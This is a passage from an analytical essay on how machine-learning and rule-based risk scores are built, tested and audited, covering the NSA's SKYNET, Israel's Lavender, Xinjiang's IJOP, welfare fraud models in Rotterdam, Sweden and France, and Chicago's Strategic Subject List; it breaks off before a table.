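There may also be some double counting. The number of tasked phones in the top 500 rose from five to 21 when the analysts added seeds from intelligence reports, and people in such reports are more likely than most to be under surveillance. The slides don't show whether the analysts removed the seeds from the ranking before counting. If they did not, some of the 21 may have been training examples.

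The analysts could have learned more by investigating who owned a random sample of the other 479 phones. They reported no such check, and described the number of tasked phones as "hopefully indicative" of how the detector would perform in real use.

### The journalist with the highest score

The highest-scoring phone among those that had traveled to Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. The NSA slide gives his photograph, watch list number and employer, and labels him a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood. Zaidan "absolutely" denied belonging to either group when The Intercept asked him. The slides contain no evidence for the label, and the NSA declined to explain it.

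Zaidan's work as a reporter explains the resemblance well. Reporters who cover militants travel to the cities where militants are and share contacts with them. Zaidan had also interviewed Osama bin Laden several times and received a number of his recorded messages. In 2002 a man with a half-covered face handed him a cassette, and in 2004 someone left a tape at his office gate. Call records would show much of this activity but not that its purpose was journalism.

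Documents from bin Laden's compound support the innocent reading. In 2010 bin Laden told his deputies to ask Zaidan for his questions about a planned documentary and to influence it only indirectly. Al-Qaeda members regarded Zaidan as a journalist they felt comfortable with. Bin Laden also worried that governments might track Zaidan to find him, and the NSA could have watched Zaidan's phone for that reason without suspecting Zaidan of anything.

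Zaidan already had a watch list number, so SKYNET did not make him a suspect. The analysts presented his score as an example of what the model could do, and the existing label made the match look like a success. If the label was wrong, the model and the watch list were both wrong about him, perhaps for the same reason. Peter Bergen, a journalist who also interviewed bin Laden, told The Intercept that by such a standard any reporter who had spent time with al-Qaeda would be suspect.

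### What the NSA did with the scores

The slides do not show that the scores led to any strike, though Ars Technica's headline raised the possibility that SKYNET had led to thousands of deaths. The Intercept notes that the US often used phone data to help select drone targets, and that Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata". These facts make a connection possible but don't establish one. Zaidan was still running Al Jazeera's bureau three years after the NSA gave him the top score.

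The second deck from The Intercept lists "courier machine learning models" among many other tools, most of which are rules that people wrote by hand. The analysts had a rough outline of a courier's weekly route "as described by the targets", and they used such details to build queries, for example for anyone who traveled to or from Peshawar every other Sunday. Other rules searched for phones that only received calls or that their owners often switched off.

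A person then read the resulting travel reports and set priorities. The instructions told analysts to find common meeting places, check which other phones were there at the same time, look for "sidekicks" who traveled with a suspect, and repeat the procedure with the phones they found. Each repetition moves further from the original evidence. Two people may be at the same bus station on the same morning because they are meeting, or only because they are catching the same bus.

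This evidence comes from the system's builders, who were writing for colleagues rather than the public. They had reason to stress their successes, but they also recorded failures and called the results preliminary. The evidence covers one stage of one project in 2012, and no public source shows which of these flaws they later fixed.

### How Unit 8200 described its method

Unit 8200, the Israeli army's signals intelligence unit, has used a similar approach. In 2023 the head of its data science and AI center, identified only as Colonel Yoav, gave a lecture at Tel Aviv University. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, draws on footage and slides from the lecture. The colonel described a tool for finding "dangerous people" that learned the features of known Hamas operatives from data on them, then rated other Palestinians by similarity.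 His team ranked the results and chose a threshold.

The Guardian's *IDF colonel discusses 'data science magic powder' for locating terrorists* (2024) also reports from the lecture that, before computing features, the unit worked out the "close circles" of the people it already knew. Contact with a suspect could therefore matter before the software had compared anyone's behavior.

The colonel said the army first deployed the tool in May 2021 and used it to find commanders of Hamas missile squads. He also stressed that people made the final decisions. He spoke before the war that began in October 2023. Abraham presents the tool he described as similar to Lavender but doesn't show that the two were the same.

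A 2021 book, *The Human-Machine Team*, gives examples of the features such a tool might use. Abraham's sources identified the book's pseudonymous author as the commander of Unit 8200. The examples include being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and changing addresses frequently. Being in the group is evidence of association, while the other two could be signs of evading surveillance. But an officer told Abraham that in war Palestinians "change phones all the time", and the war also forced most of Gaza's residents to leave their homes. No public source confirms which features Lavender used, but if it used these with weights learned in peacetime, it would have given higher scores to people who were only fleeing.

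### What six officers said about Lavender

The main evidence about Lavender comes from six Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war and worked with AI-generated targets. They spoke anonymously to Abraham, and the Guardian published its own article from the same testimony. The officers said the software rated almost all of Gaza's 2.3 million residents from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be active in the military wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. One senior officer said Israel had not routinely tracked junior members before the war, so it did not know who most of them were.

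A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely. The training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry and civil defense workers, who do rescue work. He did not consider these people militants, and he warned that training on their communications would make the system more likely to select other civilians, which is the effect of a contaminated seed list.

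The officers said Lavender sometimes mistakenly flagged police officers, civil defense workers and relatives of militants because their communication patterns resembled those of known operatives. They said it also flagged people who shared a name and nickname with an operative, or who used a phone that had once belonged to one.

The senior officer, whom Abraham calls B., also said that on days without enough targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold", and that superiors kept demanding more targets. At its peak the system marked 37,000 people, about 1.6% of the population. B. added that the number depended on how broadly the army defined a Hamas operative, and that under a broader definition the system marked police and civil defense staff.

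Lowering a threshold adds people who resemble the seeds less closely, while broadening a definition changes who the seeds are, so even the people with the highest scores may be civilians. An auditor would need the training list to detect a broadened definition, because a record of thresholds and scores could look normal.

Officers told Abraham that, besides estimating how many bystanders would die, the only remaining check before authorizing a strike on a junior target was whether the person was a man. B. said the sex check took him about 20 seconds. The army assumed that the armed groups had no women, so a woman on the list was probably a mistake. This check would catch women listed by mistake but not male rescue workers, relatives or namesakes. Two of the officers said that in the first weeks of the war, the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant.

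### What the 90% figure measured

The officers said that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected. The staff found Lavender 90% accurate at identifying affiliation with Hamas, and the army then approved general use of its lists.

This was a better test than anything in the SKYNET slides, because staff individually checked a random sample of flagged people. With 300 people in the sample, the sampling error is about three percentage points either way. Precision of 90% is also more plausible here than it would be for couriers. If 90% of the 37,000 marks were correct, the system wrongly marked 3,700 of roughly 2.27 million other residents. That is a false alarm rate of 0.16%, close to the 0.18% of the NSA's first random forest. Precision could be so much higher because Hamas has many more members than al-Qaeda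 had couriers.

But the sample measured only whether people belonged to a group, not whether they had taken part in an attack, prepared one or carried a weapon. Two men with the same affiliation would both count as correct results, even if one commanded a missile squad and the other had done nothing for the group in years. One officer asked whether someone who helps Hamas without a salary, or someone who used to belong but has left, is an operative.

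The army's lawyers hold that a member of an organized armed group is a lawful target, whatever he is doing at the time. Even on that view, the check had to establish membership of the military wing, because Hamas also governed Gaza and employed police and civil servants. B. took the remaining 10% to be people outside the military wing, but Abraham describes the sample as a test of affiliation with Hamas. If the staff who did the checking used the same loose definition as the team that built the training data, they would have counted a civil defense worker as a correct identification, and the result would not have revealed the contamination in the training data.

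The figure also applies only to the threshold in use at the time. Suppose the first 20,000 people marked were 90% correct and a lower threshold added 17,000 who were 60% correct. Overall accuracy would fall to about 76%, and nobody would know without drawing a new sample. Neither Abraham's article nor the army's replies mention such a sample.

### The Israeli military's denials

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected this account in a written reply to the Guardian, denying that it has any AI that picks out militants or "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". The IDF said that what the newspaper called a system is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources to produce current information on the military operatives of terrorist organizations, and that it is not a list of confirmed operatives whom the army may attack.

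According to the same statement, information systems are only tools for analysts, and IDF directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law and the army's additional restrictions. The army also says that its legal policy did not change during the war, and that it treats as lawful targets only members of organized armed groups and people who directly take part in hostilities.

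In the rest of its reply, the army says that commanders assess the expected military advantage and civilian harm of each strike individually, using the information they have beforehand, and do not strike if the harm would be excessive. It says it tries to reduce harm to civilians in various ways, including through its choice of munitions. It describes unguided bombs as standard in developed militaries and says that aircraft systems help pilots drop them precisely. It also says that the clear majority of the munitions it used were precision-guided. It accuses Hamas of placing fighters and equipment among civilians and using them as human shields. It "outright rejects" the claim that it had any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

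The army made similar points to Abraham, calling its software "auxiliary tools" that assist officers and denying that a kill list existed. UPI (2024) reported that a few days later the IDF spokesman Nadav Shoshani defended using Lavender to collect and analyze information before operations.

Parts of the army's denial are compatible with the officers' testimony. A directive can require an independent examination that officers under pressure reduce to 20 seconds, and a database can hold a score for each person. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the army does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. The two accounts conflict most over prediction. Colonel Yoav described software that rates people by their likeness to known militants, which is hard to distinguish from trying to predict whether someone is a militant. The denial could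 still be accurate if the army had stopped using his tool by 2024, or if it counts only a final decision as identification.

Fortune (2024) could not verify the unnamed officers' accounts. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defense research institute RUSI, concludes that nobody can fully judge the accounts unless the army opens its systems to inspection. Some details make the officers more credible. All six had direct experience, four gave the figure of 37,000, and not all were critics. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Another officer defended accepting errors with junior targets because checking each one would take too long. However, officers who agree to talk to an investigative journalist are not a random sample, and one reporter conducted the interviews.

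### Reporting since 2024

Human Rights Watch (2024) examined four digital tools the Israeli army used in Gaza, including Lavender, and found that they relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. The organization treats Lavender's score as a rating of suspected affiliation.

The largest addition is *NAZA*, a documentary first shown at the Venice film festival in September 2026 and named after the army's acronym for collateral damage. Sight and Sound's *NAZA* reports that it includes interviews with 24 Israeli intelligence and military insiders. Abraham and Szor (2026), in *‘NAZA’*, present the film as proof that the killing of civilians was calculated. The Jerusalem Post's *'NAZA' documentary premieres in Venice with Gaza war claims* reports that the film's anonymous officers allege the army built civilian casualties into targeting decisions. Having four times as many witnesses makes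 it harder to dismiss the first six as a few unhappy officers. But Abraham again helped to choose and question the witnesses, so the film is not an independent check on his earlier work.

Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, offers a reason for the pressure that B. described. According to an Israeli newspaper report he cites, the chief of staff told the cabinet two days into the war that the air force had hit 1,500 targets. The prime minister asked why it had not hit 5,000, and learned that the army did not have that many approved targets. By November 10, the army said it had attacked 15,000. That total includes all kinds of targets, such as buildings selected with other software, so it cannot show how often officers lowered Lavender's threshold.

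Other recent work mostly interprets the original testimony. In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview on the German site netzpolitik.org, the computer scientist Rainer Rehak identifies Lavender's method as positive-unlabeled learning from a few confirmed militants. His co-author, the legal researcher Taylor Kate Woodcock, describes the score as the probability of "membership in or closeness to" an armed group. Their reading fits the colonel's lecture, but Rehak's account of the data cites journalists' investigations. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) lists a 10% error margin among Lavender's features. That number appears to come from the same internal check, whose definition of an error is unclear, so the paper probably adds no independent evidence for it.

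### Relationships as grounds for suspicion in Xinjiang

Leaks from Xinjiang have exposed human-readable rules. Police there use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), which gathers data on the region's residents and flags people for officers to investigate. When the system began, most residents were Uyghurs and other Muslims. For *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), Human Rights Watch obtained a phone app that officers used to communicate with the platform and had it reverse engineered.

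The app directed officers to investigate people who used a phone registered to someone else, consumed more electricity than normal or left their home area without permission. It also listed 36 types of people for special attention, including those who seldom socialized with neighbors or often avoided using the front door. Officers also had to look into some people solely because they were related to someone who had a new phone number or links abroad.

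*China: Big Data Program Targets Xinjiang's Muslims* (Human Rights Watch, 2020) analyzes a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture. The platform had flagged them, and officials then evaluated them and sent them to political education camps. The recorded reasons included travel, religious practice, and family or other ties to people the authorities distrusted. One woman's entry cited links to "sensitive countries" because she had received four calls from a foreign number. Human Rights Watch called the number and reached her sister.

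Everything specific in this material looks like a hand-written rule, such as that officers should investigate if a car's driver is not its registered owner. Chinese officials have described the platform as predictive, and it may also contain learned models, but neither leak includes one. Human Rights Watch had the officers' app but not the central software, which draws on many other sources. *From Democracies to Autocracies* mentions records of second-hand car sales as one of them.

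Hand-written rules can be as unjust as learned patterns, but they are easier to criticize once they leak. Anyone who reads the order to investigate relatives can see that it relies on association. In a random forest with 80 features, the same reliance could be spread across hundreds of trees, and an auditor would have to run experiments to find it.

The Aksu list covers only people whom the authorities detained, so it doesn't show how many others the platform flagged but officials let go, or how often officials overruled the platform. It is also limited to one prefecture and the years 2016 to 2018. The list is useful for its stated reasons, which officials wrote for their own use and which outsiders could sometimes check, as with the sister's phone number.

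## Audits of welfare fraud models

Outsiders know more about some welfare models than about any intelligence system, because freedom-of-information laws cover welfare agencies and a few of those agencies have complied. Journalists obtained a working model in Rotterdam and the results of investigations in Sweden. In France, campaigners obtained an internal study, and the agency later published its code. Each audit lacked material that another had, so the auditors could draw different kinds of conclusions in each case.

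### Rotterdam's model and its training data

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model to score its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients for risk of fraud. Each year the city selected the people with the highest scores for investigation, about 1,000 on average. Some only had to show documents such as bank statements. Investigators visited others at home and reportedly counted toothbrushes. Small errors could lead to benefit cuts or large repayment demands.

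The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports (2023) and the magazine WIRED jointly analyzed Rotterdam's model. After nearly two years of requests, the journalists obtained the source code, the list of inputs, internal evaluations and the trained model. Rotterdam was the only one of dozens of cities to give them this much. It refused to release the training data but sent charts summarizing them, and the journalists found real records in the code behind the charts. The records contained no names or labels, so the journalists could see what kinds of people were in the data but not which of them investigators had caught.

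The model had learned from 12,707 past investigations, according to PS News (2023). The city had labeled each one "fraud" or "no fraud". This is better than a seed list because the people in the comparison group had been investigated, rather than merely being unlabeled. But the people investigated were not a random sample of recipients. According to Lighthouse Reports, some were chosen at random, while others came from anonymous tips or from themed investigations, such as one of all young men on welfare in a particular neighborhood. The city also fed the results of the model's own flags back into the training data. About half of the people in the data had broken a rule, compared with about 21% in a random sample of recipients.

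Mixing records from random checks with records from tips can create a false pattern. Suppose 20% of men and 20% of women have broken a rule. Investigators check 100 men chosen at random and find 20 violations. They then check 100 women chosen because of tips, which lead to violations more often than random selection does, and find 60. A model trained on these records will rate women as three times as risky as men, although the true rates are equal. Lighthouse Reports could not tell which groups this had affected in Rotterdam, because the records did not identify the randomly chosen cases.

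The data also included only 52 people under 27, whereas a representative sample of that size would have included about 880. Despite having so little data on young people, the model relied most heavily on age. The city's own evaluation found that age had nearly three times the influence of the next most important input, and younger people got higher scores.

According to the city's internal documents, the model was only 50% more accurate than random selection. If that refers to the share of investigations that find a violation, about 32 in 100 flagged people would have broken a rule, compared with 21 in 100 people chosen at random. The AI ethicist Margaret Mitchell, who reviewed the performance curve for the journalists, called it "essentially random guessing".

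### Conduct and circumstances among the 315 inputs

Rotterdam was mostly looking for welfare recipients who had failed to report something. Recipients in the Netherlands must tell the authorities when their living situation or finances change, so conduct evidence would be, for example, an undeclared bank deposit.

None of the inputs that Lighthouse Reports describes is of this kind. Many record circumstances, such as age, gender, neighborhood, children, roommates, the length of a relationship and the number of days spent in financial difficulty. About 20 concern language. Dozens more record a person's dealings with the welfare office, including appointments and case workers' comments on attitude and physical appearance. Keeping an appointment is conduct, but it has little to do with hiding income.

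Some of the circumstances are still relevant, because someone who shares a home or has an unstable income has more changes to report and so more chances to miss one. That makes an error more likely, but it is not evidence that any particular person made one.

Other inputs partly measured how the office kept its records. The model used a numerical code for each of 265 languages, but many recipients had the code 0, which the city admitted it did not understand. People with that code were overrepresented among the highest scores. People with weak Dutch were less likely to have any comment in fields such as "attitude", and in one of the journalists' test profiles, the missing comment raised the score slightly.

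### Changing one trait at a time

To find out how each input affected the model's scores, the journalists made two copies of the training data. They set everyone's gender to male in one copy and female in the other, and left everything else unchanged. They scored both copies and compared the results, then did the same for the other inputs. They counted a person as flagged if their score was above the cutoff for the top 10% of the original data. The table compares the results of this test with the differences between real people in the data.

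| Trait | Real people with the trait | Only this trait changed |
|---|---|---|
| Being a parent | Flagged at about 1.7 times the overall rate | Flagged at 1.09 times the overall rate (one child) |
| Not having passed the Dutch language requirement | Almost twice as likely to be flagged as those who had passed | More than 1.5 times as likely |
| Being a woman | Average score 0.01 higher than men's | Average score almost 0.02 higher |

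Most of the difference in scores between parents and other people came from traits that tend to go with having children, such as having been in a relationship, rather than from parenthood itself. Removing parenthood from the inputs would therefore have changed little. The direct penalty for being a woman was larger than the gap in scores between women and men, because other differences between the two groups offset part of it. An auditor who had only the scores of real people would have overestimated the direct effect of parenthood and underestimated that of gender.

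Small effects also add up. When the journalists changed all the measures of Dutch proficiency together, people with poor Dutch were about 2.2 times as likely to be flagged as people with good Dutch. When they gave everyone in the data the full profile of a migrant mother, more than 26% crossed the threshold, over five times the share with the profile of a single Dutch man. Some of these invented people had unlikely combinations of traits, such as being over 60 with a small child, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The journalists repeated the tests on synthetic records and mostly got similar results.

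The test cannot show whether the higher scores were warranted. If people with poor Dutch do make more reporting errors, perhaps because they must answer letters written in Dutch, a model that gave them higher scores would be accurate. Checking this would have required the labels, preferably for people chosen at random.

Rotterdam accepted the overall findings. It said its own tests had led it to similar conclusions, and that it had changed the inputs four times before stopping the model in 2021. It called the language variables an unacceptable proxy for migrant background. It also said that finding unreported changes early spares people larger repayments later. The city's code included a script to check whether the model flagged certain groups too often, but the city told Lighthouse Reports it had never run the script. The Rainforest Journalism Fund, which republished the WIRED story, adds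 that Rotterdam paused the model after government-backed auditors found that citizens could not tell whether it had flagged them. In 2023 the city was working on a replacement but would not share the details. Lighthouse Reports later also examined Amsterdam's attempt at an unbiased model.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Rotterdam's model used language, which could stand in for origin, while a model in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal used nationality directly. The scandal broke in 2019 with revelations of a damaging campaign against parents who received benefits. Officials had selected parents for investigation partly with a machine learning model, which they abandoned after the scandal. According to Lighthouse Reports, the Dutch data protection authority and Dutch media criticized the model for using inputs such as income and whether a recipient was a Dutch national.

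It is unclear how much of the harm the model caused. It was only one method of selection, and a score can lead an official to review a parent's file without determining what the official then demands. To separate the model's effect from that of the officials, an auditor would need to know what triggered each investigation and whether officials treated parents selected by the model differently from those selected in other ways. If officials were equally harsh to both groups, a fairer model would have had more effect on which parents were harmed than on how many.

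### Sweden: results without the model

The Swedish Social Insurance Agency, Försäkringskassan, refused to give journalists nearly all the information they asked for, including how many people its models had flagged. But an independent supervisory body had examined one of the models in 2018, which covered benefits for parents who stay home with a sick child, and had kept the data. The supervisory body gave the data to Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet when they asked for it.

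The data cover 6,129 people whom the agency investigated in 2017, and record whether it found a mistake in each person's application. The model had selected 5,082 of them and the agency had picked the other 1,047 at random. The random group made it possible to estimate how often different kinds of people make mistakes, which nobody could do for Rotterdam. The journalists published their analysis in November 2024. Each number in the table is the first group's figure divided by the second group's.

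| Groups compared | Selected by the model | False alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | More than 1.5 | More than 1.7 | 0.93 |
| Foreign and Swedish background | Nearly 2.5 | 2.4 | 1.20 |
| Without and with a university degree | 3.3 | More than 3 | 1.19 |
| Below and above median income | 3.0 | More than 3 | 1.09 |

The absolute false alarm rates were low because the model selected only about 0.5% of roughly 978,000 applicants. But among applicants who had made no mistake, those with low incomes were more than three times as likely to face an investigation as those with high incomes.

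The last two columns lead to conflicting conclusions for three of the four comparisons. Innocent people with a foreign background were more likely to be flagged than innocent people with a Swedish one, but a flag on someone with a foreign background was also more likely to be correct. Both can be true if people with a foreign background make more mistakes on average. A civil rights group will look at the first result, and an agency that cares about precision will look at the second. The journalists also compared each group's share of the flags with its share of the mistakes in the random sample. By that test too, the model disproportionately flagged people with a foreign background, a low income or no degree.

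The evidence of unfairness is strongest for women, because every measure supports it. The random sample did not show that women make more mistakes than men, yet the model selected women 1.5 times as often as men and was right about them slightly less often. A sample of 1,047 cannot rule out a small difference in mistakes, but one that small would not justify the difference in selection.

The journalists could not discover why. They had no code or list of inputs, so they could not tell whether the model used gender itself or something associated with it, such as part-time work. They also received a separate version of the data for each trait, so they could not examine combinations of traits, such as women with a foreign background.

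### The agency's fairness test

The journalists obtained a document describing how the agency checks its models for equal treatment. Staff first compare a group's share of the random sample with its share of the people the model selects. The model fails this step if the second share is at least double or at most half the first, or if the two differ by more than 30 percentage points. Staff move to the second step only if the model fails the first. They then compare the group's share of the people selected with its share of the mistakes found among them. If these shares differ by more than 10 percentage points, the model fails this step too, and the legal department decides whether the agency can use it anyway.

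The 2017 model would have passed. It failed the first step only for people with higher education, whose share had halved, and it passed the second step for them.

The limits are very loose. Men made up 44% of the random sample, so their share of the people selected could fall to just over 22% before the model failed. The model could therefore select about three and a half times as many women as men and still pass. The second step is weak because, if flags on men and women are equally likely to be correct, each group's share of the mistakes found will match its share of the flags, however unequal the flags are.

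The agency did not dispute the journalists' analysis. It said that being wrongly selected is no disadvantage, because a human investigator always makes the final decision, and that its models are more accurate than random selection. It declined to explain why it had a procedure for equal treatment if selection was harmless. Wrongly selected parents can also be harmed by the investigation itself, which can delay money they are entitled to.

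### What has happened in Sweden since

The Swedish data protection authority, IMY, opened an inspection in June 2025. Its letter to the agency, *Tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen*, cites the Lighthouse Reports article as one of the reasons. In September the agency replied that it had stopped using the model a little over a month earlier and had no plans to bring it back. IMY then closed the case without deciding whether the model had been legal (IMY, *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen*, 2025).

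The agency did not concede that the model was unfair. A spokesperson quoted in Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model* said the agency had stopped using the model so that it could assess whether the model complied with the EU's new AI law. The agency also no longer expected to need the model, since employers now report staff absences. An employer's record that a parent was at work on a day of claimed childcare is evidence of conduct, and it bears on the claim far more directly than income or education.

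Other risk profiles remain in use. Försäkringskassan's *Öka förmågan att använda AI och ny teknik genom datadrivet arbete* (2026), a March report to the government, describes one that compares sickness benefit with employers' pay records to find periods in which someone received both. It also describes a pilot project that combines risk profiles with network analysis, aimed at the 8% who the agency believes account for 80% of deliberate wrong payments. The agency says the pilot has led to larger repayment claims and more police reports than its ordinary checks. However, the agency itself decides whom to report to the police, so police reports are weak evidence that those people cheated. The first tool relies more on evidence of conduct, and the second more on evidence of association. The report does not break down either tool's results by group.

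### France's published score

France's family benefits fund, CNAF, pays benefits to 13.8 million households every month and uses a score to help decide whom to check. The digital rights group La Quadrature du Net obtained the source code of older versions and published an analysis in November 2023. According to a document from the Assemblée nationale, the program gave each trait a weight between −0.81 and +0.89, added the weights up and converted the total into a score from 0 to 1.

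CNAF kept the model it used from late 2019 secret, but on January 15, 2026 it released the code for the model that had just replaced that one. CNAF's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026) gives the new model's inputs and weights and the reasons for them.

The new model avoids the main problem with Rotterdam's training data. CNAF trained it on 12,000 randomly chosen households that it had checked in an annual survey, so earlier suspicions had no influence on who was in the data. CNAF also keeps the model fixed for several years instead of retraining it on the results of the model's own flags. The model looks for households that CNAF has overpaid by at least €600 in total over at least six months. In the random sample, 18% of households had been overpaid by that much for that long.

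CNAF excluded nationality, gender, address, and records of previous checks and of how often people contacted the fund. It kept a sensitive trait only if benefit rules could explain a link to overpayment. For example, having a child over 19 raises a parent's score because parents lose benefits if the child earns too much, and they may forget to report the child's job. During the switch to income forms that the fund pre-fills, CNAF combines two models, one for the months before the change and one for the months after.

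The published weights are odds ratios. An odds ratio of 2.7 raises odds of 1 to 4, which is a 20% chance, to odds of 2.7 to 4, or about 40%. The table lists some of these ratios, along with the share of households in the random sample that had a large overpayment.

| Household | Odds ratio, before pre-filled forms | Odds ratio, with pre-filled forms | Share with a large overpayment |
|---|---|---|---|
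| Receives over €250 a month in the top-up for low earners | 2.7 | 2.6 | 42% |
| Receives over €1,400 a month in all benefits | 1.9 | 2.9 | 33% |
| Has a child over 19 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 32% |
| Earns at least twice the minimum wage | 0.5 | 0.4 | 4% |
| Has a guardian who manages its file | 0.3 | 0.3 | 6% |

Nearly all of these are circumstances. Only the newer of the two models includes anything close to evidence of conduct. It multiplies a household's odds by 2.9 if the household has at least twice lowered the income on a pre-filled form, by an average of more than €150 a month, and nobody has verified the changes. Minutes of an ethics committee meeting from CNAF (2025) describe such corrections as very rare and usually mistaken.

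### Who still ranks highest in France

As with Facebook's restricted advertising tool, leaving out sensitive traits did not remove the differences between groups. In October 2025, CNAF's statisticians compared households with the top 5% of scores to all recipients, under both the old and new models. La Quadrature du Net and 14 other organizations, which have asked France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, to end the use of the score, submitted the study to the court. According to La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations* (2026), a court brief, the same groups were overrepresented under both models, including single parents (especially single mothers), people on low incomes, and households with a member from outside the EU. The brief does not give the size of the differences.

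CNAF told the court that its own study was not reliable or significant enough to prove discrimination. One difficulty is that officials check far fewer than 5% of households on the basis of the score, so the people they check could differ from the group in the study. La Quadrature du Net replies that officials made about 254,000 such checks in 2021, covering 1.9% of households, and that nearly all would fall within the top 5% of scores. It also quotes ethics committee minutes, according to which officials check almost every household in the top 1%. The same groups are therefore probably overrepresented among the people checked, though only figures on actual checks could prove it. CNAF says it will now collect those figures.

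CNAF also argues that means-tested benefits make some focus on poorer households unavoidable, and that selecting households at random would lead to more checks on people with no income. Its random sample supports the first point. Overpayments were more common among low earners than among those earning twice the minimum wage, so the difference in scores is not just a product of biased training data. The court has to decide whether that justifies checking low earners more often. La Quadrature du Net accepts that the fund may use family and income data to calculate benefits but objects to its using them to decide whom to investigate.

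The two sides also disagree about how much the decision to inspect depends on the score. CNAF says that inspectors use other information and plan their visits partly to save travel. Yet minutes from CNAF (2025) record a warning to the fund that a court could treat the score as an automated decision even if a person is involved. Ten more organizations joined the case in January 2026, and La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) calls on the Conseil d'État to refer the case to the EU's top court. When the groups filed their brief at the end of that month, the case was still open and the new model was in use.

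### What each level of access allows

| Access | Example | What an auditor can establish | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some of the inputs | Dutch childcare benefits | That the model used nationality | How much nationality changed a score |
| Code with weights | France | Which traits raise the score, and by how much | Who ends up at the top, without data on the population |
| A working model and realistic records | Rotterdam | The effect of changing one trait or several | Whether higher scores match higher rates of error |
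| Results for flagged people and a random sample | Sweden | Which groups the model wrongly flags more often | Which inputs cause the difference |

An auditor who could run a model on a random sample of people with known results would have the advantages of both the Rotterdam and the Swedish audits. CNAF already has what it needs to do this. It could score the households in its annual survey and publish the false alarm rate for each nationality and family type, without revealing anything about individuals. It would have to use households that were not in the training data, but the survey produces 6,000 new ones every year.

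The audits of Rotterdam, Sweden and France used different methods, but all found that women or single mothers, people with little money and people of foreign origin were more likely to get high scores. This held for a model with 315 inputs and for one with 17, and for training data that agencies had collected in very different ways. The three models were not necessarily wrong about these groups to the same degree. The Swedish data show a clear error only for women, while the French data suggest that much of the difference between income groups is real.

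### What the agencies counted as fraud

Even the best of these audits measured mistakes that investigators had found, and few of those were known to be fraud. Rotterdam's "fraud" label covered both deliberate and accidental violations. The Swedish data recorded only whether an application contained a mistake, yet the agency sent the people with the highest scores to investigators who handle cases of suspected intent.

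The Swedish agency's estimate of total fraud has a similar weakness. Its case workers checked a random sample of applications and found at least one wrongly paid day in 20.2% of them. The agency counted every application with two or more such days as fraud, although nobody had looked into the parents' intentions. By that rule, nearly a quarter of the applications with mistakes were fraudulent. Lighthouse Reports calculates that the figure would be just over 6% with a cutoff of four days. The agency would not explain why it had chosen two. In 2023 prosecutors reported the outcome of 1,054 cases the agency had sent them about this benefit, and 249 had ended in a conviction or a plea bargain.

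CNAF says more openly that its model looks for overpayments and that fraud requires intent. In 2024, 7% of the checks prompted by the score ended with the fund classifying the case as fraud. The score may still be useful for recovering money, but a high score is poor evidence of dishonesty.

Even when investigators check a random sample of people, they will find a wrongly reported salary more easily than unrecorded cash. A model trained on their findings will favor the kinds of error that paperwork reveals, and people with several benefits and changing incomes have the most paperwork.

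CNAF's explanations for its weights fit this account. It says that households with a guardian have a lower risk because someone helps them with their declarations, and that households receiving the top-up for low earners have a higher risk because its forms are frequent and confusing. The fund plans to use the model to help prevent overpayments as well as find them. It has also begun to fill in the income forms itself. A year after extending this nationwide, it reported that recipients accepted 96% of the forms without asking for a change.

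## What happened when flags were acted on and checked

An audit of scores can show whom a model flags, but it takes other records to learn what officials did with the flags, whether the flags were right and whether acting on them helped anyone. Such records exist for a police list in Chicago, a welfare model in Amsterdam and tax audits in the United States.

### A list of likely victims in Chicago

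In March 2013 Chicago's police department began a pilot of the Strategic Subject List (SSL), a list of people at high risk of gun violence. The Illinois Institute of Technology built its model. Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood evaluated the pilot for the research organization RAND in *Predictions put into practice* (2016).

Version 1.0 estimated a person's risk of becoming a homicide victim, so its seeds were homicide victims rather than suspects. It used only two features, both counts of links in the department's arrest records. A person had a first-degree link to a victim if police had arrested the two together before the victim was killed. A person had a second-degree link if police had arrested them with someone who had a first-degree link. The model counted links from the past five years and gave recent ones more weight.

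The estimated risk rose faster with each additional link. For some people with many links, the formula gave odds thousands of times those of the general public. The developers capped the score at "500+" because odds that high probably came from the shape of the curve.

Both features are association evidence, since neither records violence by the person being scored. Using them to predict victims is reasonable, because a man whose friends keep getting shot may be in danger whatever he has done himself. The same links are much weaker evidence that he will shoot somebody.

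The department planned to list the 20 highest-scoring people in each district, plus everyone whose score was at the cap. Headquarters staff then revised the selection using their own intelligence, and 426 people ended up on the list. District commanders got almost no guidance on what to do with the names. Most told officers to contact the people listed, either by visiting them at home or when officers happened to notice them. Nobody mentioned the list in over two-thirds of the 48 presentations that the researchers observed at the department's performance meetings.

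The department was unwilling to list some high-scoring people at random and leave others off, which would have been the cleanest test. Saunders and colleagues instead drew on the many high-scoring people who had not made the list. They started with 17,754 people who had at least one link to a homicide victim, and gave more weight to those who most resembled the listed people in age, arrests, police contacts and other respects. The weighted group was equivalent to a comparison group of 273 people. Listed people still had higher average risk scores (269 against 209), so the researchers adjusted for that as well.

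The table compares the two groups over the following year. A ratio of 1 means no difference.
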